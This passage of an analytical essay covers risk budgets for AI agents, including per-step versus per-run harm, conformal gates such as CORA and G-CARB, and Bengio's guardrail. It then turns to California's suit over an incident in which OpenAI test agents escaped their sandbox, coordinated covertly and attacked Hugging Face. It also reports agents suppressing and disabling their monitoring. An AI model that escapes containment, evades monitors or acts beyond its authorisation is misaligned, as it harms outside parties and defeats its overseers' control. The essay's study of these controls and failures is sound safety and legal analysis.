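Mathematicians call this the union bound. For the two skiers, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, the sum is 8% and the true chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%. The difference is the chance that both are innocent, which the sum includes twice. Unlike the formula 1 − (1 − h)^T, the union bound holds no matter how the actions depend on one another, so it never understates the total as long as the individual estimates are right.

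### Dividing up a budget

Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance of harm in a run of 10,000 actions. If it divides this risk equally, each action may carry a risk of one in a million. If the actions are independent, the total risk is then 0.995%, so the limit is barely stricter than necessary. But if a single hidden flaw would make every action fail together, the total risk is only one in a million, and the limit is 10,000 times stricter than necessary.

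Equal shares are also wasteful because most of an agent's actions are nearly harmless. A ledger like a broker's allows uneven shares, as long as the total estimated risk stays within 1%. If 9,990 routine actions carry a risk of one in 10 million each, they use up about 0.1%. That leaves 0.9% for the other ten actions, or 0.09% each, which is 900 times the equal share. Each estimate must account for what has already happened in the run, because the risk of sending an email depends on what the agent has read.

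Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, wrote an algorithm that looks for the best uneven split. They study chains of specialised agents, each of which does one part of a task and can incur a loss, for example by flying a drone too close to a wall. The algorithm divides the budget to minimise the level of loss that the chain will probably stay below. In a simulated navigation task with eight agents in a row and a 10% budget, it gave one agent 2.3% and another nothing. For independent losses, they prove that with enough data the union bound wastes at most half a percentage point of a 10% budget. In simulations, the bound was reasonably accurate up to a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' losses, but became inaccurate when the losses were perfectly correlated.

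A budget for one run is not enough for a product that people use a million times. The sum of the risks is also the expected number of harms, even when it exceeds 100%. A million runs with a 1% chance of harm each will include 10,000 harmful runs on average, even if every run stays within its budget.

The developer therefore has to start with an acceptable risk for the whole deployment and divide it among runs and actions. If it could justify ten harmful runs in a million, each run gets a risk budget of 1 in 100,000, and each action in a 10,000-action run gets 1 in a billion. No developer can confirm a risk that small by watching the agent, because it would need to see about 3 billion harmless actions to be 95% confident. It must instead estimate each action's risk before the agent takes it, as one proposal does, or control the total risk without knowing the individual risks, as the other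 does.

### A guardrail that uses a cautious estimate

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that rejects an action when a cautious estimate of its chance of harm exceeds a threshold. They explain the caution by imagining a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The average of their predictions may be too low even when the correct member foresees harm, whereas the most pessimistic prediction is always at least as high as the true chance of harm.

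Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail weighs them. It works as follows:

1. The system starts with many theories of how the world works and gives each a probability.
2. After every observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by how likely that theory made the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Theories that predict well gain weight.
3. When an agent proposes an action, the system works out the chance of harm under each theory.
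4. It picks a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and uses that theory's chance of harm as its estimate.
5. If the estimate is above the threshold, it rejects the action.

The fourth step is the difficult one. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
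| C | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The ordinary average is the sum of the products, about 3.6%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action. One version of the cautious estimate uses the theory with the largest product. That is theory C, so the estimate is 60% and the guardrail would reject the action.

The other version ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. If the fraction is 10%, theory C drops out because its probability of 5% is less than 10% of the combined 100%, and the estimate is 2%. If the fraction is 4%, theory C stays in and the estimate is 60%, so the designer's choice of fraction decides whether the agent may act.

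Bengio and colleagues prove that both versions can give an upper limit on the true risk if the true theory is among those the system started with. The version that uses the largest product needs enough observations, all drawn independently from the same source. An agent's observations don't meet this condition, because its actions affect what it sees next. The version with the fraction doesn't need this assumption. With a chosen level of confidence, its estimate never falls below the true risk, as long as the fraction is small enough. If the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the designer wants 95% confidence, the fraction must be below 1 in 20,000. The system then has to consider some very implausible theories, and a few of them will probably predict disaster from almost any action.

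### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm gives a random reward around its own average, which depends on a hidden pattern. The agent learns the pattern from the rewards and tends to pull the arms it expects to give the highest rewards. But a reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the run, so pursuing high rewards conflicts with safety. A run also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers averaged the results over 10,000 runs.

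A guardrail that kept very implausible theories rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward, even at the higher thresholds. With a guardrail that kept only the leading theories, few actions were rejected, and the agent often died but collected more reward. At the highest threshold reported, 0.1, it died so early and so often that its reward began to fall. The guardrail that used the ordinary average prevented all deaths at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones.

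For comparison, the researchers gave one guardrail the true chance of harm for every action. It prevented nearly all deaths when the threshold was low enough, but at a threshold of 0.1 the agent still died often. Better estimates could not have prevented these deaths, because the guardrail already had the true probabilities. If every pull carries a 10% risk, which the threshold permits, the chance of dying within 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

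A per-action threshold therefore lets risk accumulate even in ideal conditions. Under the union bound, keeping the risk of a whole run within 10% would require either limiting each of the 25 pulls to 0.4% or keeping a running total, which would allow a few larger risks but stop the agent before the total passed 10%. The guardrail keeps no running total, but its estimates could be used for one, because if each is at least as high as the true risk, their sum is at least as high as the true total. The risk budget must also cover the chance that the guarantee itself fails. At 95% confidence, that chance alone could be 5%, so a 1% budget would need far higher confidence and even more pessimistic estimates.

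Those estimates would quickly exhaust a ledger. An overestimate on one action may block only that action, but a ledger adds up all the overestimates, so the agent may have to stop after taking very little real risk. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the problems they have not solved. They also don't yet know how to efficiently calculate the probabilities of realistic theories, how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something the system can estimate, or how to correct for the errors of a neural network that only approximates the calculation.

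### Scientist AI

Bengio's later paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), places the guardrail inside a larger design called "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Developers could use it to check another AI's proposed actions and reject those whose estimated chance of harm is too high. If a safety policy is ambiguous and some interpretations suggest harm, the guardrail can point towards the safest option. According to the paper, it could also assess long-term harm. If "harm" means harm at any later point in the run, a single estimate is enough and no ledger is necessary, but the system then has to predict everything the agent will do next.

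Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. In its paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the guardrail instead compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, and measures the difference in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

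Suppose the designer sets that factor at two. The guardrail then withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in a million, because the odds rise by a factor of about 1,000. But it allows an answer that raises the chance from 10% to 15%, which adds far more risk, because the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.6. Comparing an answer with silence is sensible, since the answer is not to blame for harm that would have happened anyway. But a risk budget adds up probabilities, so a developer that wanted one would have to measure the increase in probability instead.

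The paper has people decide which event counts as harm in this design. It also points out that withholding can itself be risky. When the guardrail checks an agent's actions rather than answers, the designer has to supply a conservative default. This matters for a hospital agent that has cancelled a patient's old prescription but not yet entered the new one, because stopping it there could be the worst option.

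LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mainly claims that the predictor would be honest. According to the paper, training never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. LawZero says that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Such honesty would make the guardrail more trustworthy, but an honest predictor can still misjudge how likely an email is to leak something.

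LawZero expects Scientist AI to examine the actions, responses and history of other AI systems and block those that may cause harm. The system is still under development, so for now no developer could reasonably be blamed for not using it. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to the next phase of the work, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

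### A threshold set from recorded cases

The other proposal uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that doesn't require knowing the probability of harm. It takes any score meant to rise with danger, tests different thresholds on recorded cases, and picks the most permissive one that would have kept harm within the budget. A poor score leads to more interruptions, but the limit on harm still holds on average if future cases resemble the recorded ones.

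Much then depends on what counts as a case. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats each action as a case. Its system supervises agents that operate a mobile phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below the threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise, a second model recommends whether to abort, ask the user or reconsider. In a test on 1,075 held-out actions with a 5% budget, CORA executed about 90% of the actions automatically, and 26 harmful actions (2.42% of the total) went ahead.

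Feng and colleagues suggest that a user could set the budget at 1%, so that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. This would allow an agent that takes 100 actions per run to take one harmful action per run on average. If the harms were independent, about 63% of runs would include at least one.

CORA also judges each action by what is visible at that moment. The people who labelled the test data saw the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, but could not use anything that happened later. This rule is reasonable because the Guardian doesn't have that information either, but the labels may miss harm that results from several actions together.

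Even for one system, the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. On 150 dangerous phone tasks that Feng and colleagues wrote, 4.37% of all steps were both harmful and executed with CORA, compared with 3.58% for an agent called AutoGLM without CORA. Among executed steps alone, the harmful share was 5.34% with CORA and 6.42% for AutoGLM. CORA looks worse on the first measure because it let far more steps go ahead. Neither measure gives the user's chance of getting through a task unharmed.

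### How a low rate per step can hide a high rate per run

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on harm per step can fail to limit harm per run. The proof considers runs of equal length in which harm can occur only at the last action. Suppose each run has 100 actions and half of the runs end in harm. The rate of harm per step is 1% in a harmful run and zero in a harmless one. Every run therefore satisfies a 1% limit on harm per step, although the chance of harm in a run is 50%.

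The example works for any limit and any chance of harm above it, if the runs are long enough. It also means that an agent could appear safer by taking more harmless steps, because one serious leak in a run of 10,000 actions is a rate of 0.01%.

Their alternative, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), counts whole runs. It starts with a harm ledger, a list of the kinds of harm the developer chose to count. Each entry begins at 0 and changes to 1 if that harm occurs in the actions the agent has executed. It stays at 1 even if the agent later repairs the damage. In the main version, the loss for the run is 1 if any entry is 1, and otherwise 0.

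The developer uses the ledger to set the threshold. It records n runs in which no gate was operating, then replays each one to see where a gate with a given threshold would have stopped it. If the harm occurred before that point, the run counts as harmful. The developer chooses the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of harmful runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk budget for a run. With 492 recorded runs and a budget of 5%, the left side stays within the limit if the gate would have let through no more than 23 harmful runs.

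The extra 1 counts the next run as harmful before its outcome is known. Roughly speaking, if the next run is of the same kind as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 runs in the set that combines them. At most a share α of that set is harmful, so the chance that the next run is harmful is at most α. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, because the argument treats each run as a single case.

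While the agent is working, CARB's gate scores each proposed action and compares the score with a fixed threshold. Unlike a broker, it doesn't keep a running total. The developer accounts for whole runs beforehand, when setting the threshold. Yu and colleagues' method therefore controls the accumulated risk of a run on average, though it checks only individual actions during use.

### What the gate needs to see

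The gate can work well only if it has the information that distinguishes a dangerous action from a harmless one. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note and emails the note outside the organisation. A gate that checks only the email may be unable to distinguish it from an ordinary message.

They calculate the effect of this missing information. Suppose 20% of runs end with an email that leaks something, 80% end with a harmless one, and the information available to the check is the same in both cases. The check must then stop both kinds equally often. To keep harm within 5% of all runs, it can let through at most a quarter of the leaks, so it must also stop at least three quarters of the harmless emails. A developer that withholds information from its check therefore has to accept either more harm or many more interruptions.

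G-CARB is a version of CARB that selects the relevant history. It traces visible links between the agent's actions, such as a shared file name or piece of text, from a private source to the proposed outgoing action. In the example, it would keep the certificate, the note and the email, and leave out unrelated work. It then adds up fixed weights for warning signs, so the gate doesn't have to call another AI model.

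### The AgentDojo test

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks while some of the data it reads contains hostile instructions. They recorded 984 runs from each of two fairly small AI models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The ledger covered five kinds of harm: leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions such as messages, and security events. It recorded harm in 130 of the Qwen2.5 runs and 221 of the Qwen3 runs.

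They randomly split each set into 492 runs for setting the threshold and 492 for testing it, and repeated this 200 times. For comparison, they also set a threshold by limiting the rate of harm per step. The table gives averages over the 200 splits.

| Model and budget | Harmful runs with no gate | Harm per step, per-step method | Harmful runs, per-step method | Harmful runs, G-CARB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
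| Qwen2.5, 5% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 13.3% | Under 10% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 22.5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 22.5% | 4.4% | 22.5% | Under 10% |

The per-step method met its own target every time, but in three of the four settings it allowed as much harm as having no gate at all. The Qwen2.5 figures imply that the harmful runs had only about five actions each, so even short runs diluted the harm enough to pass. The effect would be much greater in the long runs that companies now build agents for.

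This is good evidence that the unit matters, but the comparison is imperfect. The per-step method used only the proposed action, while G-CARB also used some of the history, so part of the difference may come from the extra information rather than the target. The researchers also built the per-step method themselves instead of copying CORA, which uses a trained model to score each action. The result therefore shows a weakness in the kind of target CORA uses, but not that CORA itself would have done as badly.

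The evidence for G-CARB's choice of history is weaker. On AgentDojo, selecting the same number of records at random worked about as well. The choice mattered in 320 artificial runs, of which 80 leaked private data and 240 only resembled leaks. G-CARB stopped all the leaks and none of the harmless runs in the test sets. A gate that saw the full history also stopped all the leaks, but it halted a third of the harmless runs. Since the researchers designed both the runs and the gate, the results show that the idea can work but are little evidence of how often it would help in practice.

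### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the harms on the ledger. If a hospital's ledger lists only data leaks and payments, the gate could meet its budget while the agent discharged patients too early. Somebody also has to recognise the listed harms in the records, and nobody has independently checked Yu and colleagues' ledger for errors. In the main version, a leaked telephone number counts the same as a leaked medical history. The ledger can give some kinds of harm more weight than others, but someone has to choose the weights.

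A ledger that covers one run at a time also misses some combined harm. It could record the clinic's purchasing agent emptying the depot through 50 orders in one run, but if the agent placed one order in each of 50 runs, every run would look harmless. A running total of doses across runs would catch both cases.

The guarantee holds only on average, and only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. A model update or new customers, tools or types of task can break that condition. The developer also has to record those runs without a gate. For dangerous tasks this means using a sandbox, which may differ from real use in ways that matter.

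The average guarantee also doesn't ensure that any particular developer's threshold is safe. Suppose a developer has 99 recorded runs and a budget of 1%. The formula accepts a threshold only if it would have let through no harmful runs. A threshold with a true risk of 2%, twice the budget, would still pass that test about 13.5% of the time. The guarantee holds on average because other sets of recorded runs would lead to stricter thresholds, but it doesn't protect the customers of a developer whose sample made a risky threshold look safe.

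Ninety-nine is also the smallest number of runs that could support a 1% budget. Even if none of the recorded runs is harmful, the left side of the formula is 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs at least 1/α − 1 runs. A budget of 5% requires 19 runs, and a budget of 0.1% requires 999. The budget of 1 in 100,000 for the million-run deployment would require 99,999 runs, none of which could be harmful at the chosen threshold. Collecting that many runs is possible for short, automated tasks, but hardly possible for work that takes an agent several days.

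Strict budgets can also make the agent useless. With a 5% budget, G-CARB stopped about half of the Qwen2.5 runs and 99% of the Qwen3 runs. With a 2.5% budget, it stopped every Qwen3 run. Qwen2.5 finished its task without interruption in fewer than 1% of runs at that setting, compared with 43.6% without the gate. In a small live trial with Qwen2.5 and a 5% budget, the gate stopped 22 of 48 runs that contained an attack and 7 of 16 that did not. One of the attacked runs still ended in a recorded harm.

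Stopping the agent doesn't always prevent the harm either. The gate hands control to a person or a sandbox, and the ledger counts nothing after the handover. A person who has dealt with dozens of unnecessary stops may approve the action anyway, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. Yu and colleagues did not study what happens after the handover, so the total harm from a system with such a gate could exceed its budget.

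### Risk budgets and reasonable care

It would be unfair to call a developer careless merely because it did not use CARB. The method dates from October 2026, has been tested on two small models, and stops most of the work at strict budgets.

A developer that knows roughly how often its checks miss a harmful action, and how many actions its agents take, can multiply the two. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures of this kind for their checks, though neither figure is the risk per action. A developer that reports a low rate of harm per action but has never worked out the expected harm per run or per year has skipped an easy calculation, and it may have needed the result before deploying the agent. It would be worse for a developer to know that the rate per run is high and advertise only the rate per action.

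A developer that sets a budget has better evidence of care, because it had to decide which harms count, how many it will tolerate and what data supports its threshold. As with a safety case, the records of these decisions also show what it knew. If it accepted a 1% risk of harm per run and expected a million runs, it could not later call the 10,000 harmful runs unforeseeable.

The size of the budget matters much more than whether there is one. At a budget of 20%, G-CARB set a threshold for Qwen2.5 that let every action through, because only 13.3% of the runs were harmful without the gate. A developer in that position could truthfully claim to have a calibrated gate with a statistical guarantee, even though the gate stopped nothing. Anyone assessing the developer should therefore ask how much harm there was without the gate and why the developer chose that budget.

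The reasons for changing the limit later deserve the same attention. A company whose gate stops 99% of runs will be under pressure to raise the limit, as a broker is when a good customer's order is refused. Raising it may be right if the original figure was arbitrary or most of the stops were false alarms. If the only reason is customer complaints, the company has learned that its agent can't do the work at the risk it had called acceptable, and has decided to accept more risk on behalf of people who may never have heard of the agent.

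Omissions from the ledger can also be evidence of fault. Yu and colleagues warn that reading the average as a guarantee about every run, or treating an incomplete ledger as full protection, could encourage unsafe deployment. As with a safety case, the hardest omission to excuse would be a harm that had already occurred in the developer's own tests.

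## The Hugging Face attack and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share open-source AI models. In November, the state of California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state blames OpenAI for deciding to test dangerous models in an environment that could not contain them, so its case doesn't depend on which of the agents' actions a check should have blocked.

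### The attack

The agents were taking part in a test of their skill at cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. It found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. The agents took roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to the AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). That is about 25 actions for each attacking agent, or one every 12 seconds across the group.

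No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

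OpenAI did not stop the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report says the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. When OpenAI later replayed the attack with expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, so better monitoring might have given staff time to intervene.

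The attack is an imperfect example of harm from actions that had each passed a check. The sandbox was supposed to limit what the agents could reach, and it did not judge individual actions. OpenAI had in effect approved in advance whatever the agents did inside it, as it had with the Codex actions that never reached a reviewer, but that approval did not cover anything they did to an outside company. OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Many of the 17,600 actions therefore probably met no check. It is unclear how many of them an automated monitor examined at the time, or whether it wrongly accepted any.

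In a test of cyberattack skills, the testers want to see hostile commands. The same command may be correct against a simulated target and illegal against a real one, so a per-action check that could not distinguish between the two targets would have had no sound basis for approving it.

### What California alleges

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

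In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's "decision to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state rejects the idea that the agents went "rogue" because that word puts the focus on the agents rather than the company.

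To support the claim, the state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks by themselves. It alleges that OpenAI also knew the models behaved unpredictably and might take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. According to the state, OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments, yet it assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy for handling models with dangerous capabilities.

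If these allegations are true, there is a strong case that the harm was foreseeable. A test that asks capable models to attack computers carries an obvious risk that they will attack the wrong ones, even though nobody could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that it built the sandbox because it foresaw this risk. The dispute would then be over whether OpenAI had good reason to believe the sandbox would contain the agents.

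Removing a model's safeguards during tests is defensible in itself, because it helps the developer find out before release what the model could do at worst when nothing makes it refuse. But with the model's own restraints gone, the sandbox and the monitoring were nearly the only protections left, so a flaw in the sandbox that might be tolerable with an ordinary model became much more serious.

The most important allegation about OpenAI's state of mind is that, in the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, OpenAI ran the later tests knowing that its containment had failed, and would have no more excuse than if it had kept using the long-running model after its first failure. If everyone missed the signs, the fault lies in the monitoring, and OpenAI can still argue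 that it would have stopped had it known.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The alleged access came before the Hugging Face attack, so it would have been a good warning if OpenAI had noticed it then. If OpenAI learned of it only after the attack, it is evidence of poor monitoring but not of a decision to ignore a known danger.

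### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure is probably the most damaging fact in the complaint because the state attributes it to OpenAI itself. But IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might only mean that an agent posted something on the wrong website, though one involved 700 agents attacking a company.

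Assessing the figure also requires knowing the number of test runs. Eighty incidents would be a rate of 1 in 100 over 8,000 runs, but 1 in 100,000 over 8 million. The lower rate would not necessarily excuse OpenAI, because a company that plans 8 million runs at that rate can expect about 80 incidents.

The timing of the incidents matters even more. If most of them happened before July and OpenAI knew about them, it could hardly claim that the Hugging Face attack was a surprise. If most happened later, they have little bearing on the decision to run the July test but count heavily against the decision to keep testing. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. A short pause may be enough to fix a specific fault, but it is less convincing if the company doesn't yet know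 why it keeps losing control.

The state says it lacks this information because OpenAI has withheld it. The attorney general had announced the subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state complains that OpenAI replied with "self-serving blog posts", public information and a few dozen redacted communications (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case continues, the state will be able to demand internal records, which could establish what staff knew and when.

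Bonta also blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This may be true, but it is harder to prove than a missing monitor. It also adds less to the case, because a company with a good culture would still be at fault if it ran such a test without adequate containment.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The first of the state's two claims uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including ones that don't harm competitors. To prove fraud under this law, the state generally has to show only that a practice was likely to deceive the public, not that the company meant to. The case therefore covers OpenAI's promises of secure testing and close monitoring, and OpenAI could lose on this point without any ruling on the agents' conduct.

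Punishing broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. If OpenAI had never published a monitoring policy, the state would have had one fewer statement to call misleading. A 2025 California law, SB 53, partly prevents this by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still write a vague framework, so a law that punishes broken promises works best alongside a minimum standard for what companies must promise.

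The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal action against conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. A court can order whoever is responsible to end the nuisance. California courts require the interference with the public to be substantial and unreasonable, and they judge reasonableness partly by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. According to IBTimes UK, the state considers unsafe testing not useful enough to society to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and internet users. That comparison depends heavily on the word "unsafe". Testing powerful models has considerable social value, so the court should ask what would be lost by testing them in a better sandbox.

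California courts have used public nuisance law to judge a business decision without tracing each of its effects. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Prosecutors did not have to prove whose paint was in which house. A similar approach would suit the Hugging Face attack, because nobody could sensibly assign a share of the harm to each of 17,600 actions.

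But lead paint was already in many homes, while the state's theory depends partly on future risk. The state argues that a loss of control could endanger almost any service that uses a computer or the internet, which a judge may find too broad. Its evidence also includes OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That makes the future risk more concrete, because an agent that can switch off its monitor can remove the safeguard that should reveal its other failures.

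### The remedies

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to order OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition and to give up its profits from the alleged misconduct. It seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

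The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the statute leaves to the courts. If a court counted 80 losses of control, the maximum for the two defendants would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

If the court counted each of the 17,600 hostile actions, the maximum penalty would be $88 million. It could instead count misleading statements, as a California appeals court did in 2022 when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The choice between judging actions and judging decisions therefore affects the size of the penalty, even in a case that mainly concerns a decision.

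The court order is the more important remedy, because a $400,000 penalty would mean almost nothing to OpenAI and an order could fix the problem that the state complains of. But a judge would have to specify what a secure testing environment is and how OpenAI must show that it has one, and engineers are still working this out. An order simply to test its models safely would be nearly impossible to enforce. The court could instead require OpenAI to prepare a safety case before each dangerous test and have an outside expert examine it, much as the SEC required Knight Capital to hire a consultant.

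### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found, according to NPR. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. If several careful companies had the same failure, it is harder to argue that a reasonable developer would have avoided it. But common practice is not a complete defence, since a whole industry can be careless. His argument also helps the state, because a danger that every major laboratory had identified is foreseeable, though much depends on when they identified it. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents at the end of July, after the attack on Hugging Face, so some of this shared knowledge may have come too late to affect OpenAI's decision.

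CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the other part of Pusateri's reply, that OpenAI has since made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. These steps are relevant to whether the court needs to order changes now, but they don't justify the decision to run the test in July. California's rules of evidence also generally prevent the state from using precautions taken after an event to prove that the defendant was at fault before it, so that companies aren't afraid to fix what went wrong.

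The state has yet to prove its claims. OpenAI has not admitted breaking the law, and, according to IBTimes UK, no court has ruled on whether it did so or created a public nuisance. In his newsletter on the Sunday after filing, Bonta repeated the allegation that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

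### AB 316: autonomy is no defence

Under California's AB 316, a developer in OpenAI's position may not argue in its defence that its agents caused the harm autonomously. The 2025 statute has applied since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It covers defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

Under the statute, a defendant may still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI could not escape liability by pointing out that no human had directed the attack. It could still argue that a reasonable company would not have expected the sandbox to fail, that a supplier's faulty software was partly responsible, or that some of Hugging Face's losses had another cause.

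AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable either. The plaintiff must still prove every part of an ordinary claim. Courts sometimes excuse a careless person when someone else's deliberate and unexpected act comes between the carelessness and the harm. AB 316's main effect is to stop a defendant from using this defense by arguing that its own agent was the independent wrongdoer.

A skilled lawyer can recover part of the forbidden argument by rewording "the agent acted autonomously" as "we could not have foreseen what the agent would do," which is a permitted argument about foreseeability. The two arguments can rest on much the same evidence, because the more autonomous an agent is, the harder its particular actions are to foresee. The answer is to ask what the company could foresee about the whole deployment, for instance that one of its agents might eventually escape.

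It is less clear whether AB 316 applies to the state's own suit. The statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the attorney general sues on behalf of the people of California, most of whom the agents did not harm. This may not matter much, because the state's accusations are about OpenAI's own misleading statements and unsafe testing. The agents' autonomy would be a weak defense to either accusation even without the statute.

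### Why computer-crime law fits badly

If OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face's systems, prosecutors could have charged them with hacking. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. California's equivalent, section 502 of its Penal Code, requires the person to act knowingly. The agents had no permission from Hugging Face, but it is difficult to find a person who had the necessary intent.

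An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be guilty of a crime. A company can be guilty, but normally only through the conduct and state of mind of the people who work for it. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and there is no public evidence that any of them intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents may have acted very purposefully, but no legal rule attributes an agent's apparent purpose to the company that runs it.

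Criminal law covers people who commit crimes through someone who cannot be guilty. An adult who sends a small child to steal from a shop is guilty of theft, but only because the adult wanted the child to steal. This rule would apply to a person who told an agent to hack a competitor, but not to a company that was merely careless about what its agent might do.

Prosecutors might try to show wilful blindness, which means believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. They could make this argument if OpenAI's staff saw signs of an escape and chose not to look further, though it fits awkwardly with a law that requires intentional access. The argument would fail if staff missed the signs because their monitoring was poor. The Act also covers intruders who cause damage unintentionally, but only if the intrusion itself was intentional. A victim who sues for compensation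 under the Act must also prove intentional access, because the civil claim depends on a violation of the criminal provisions.

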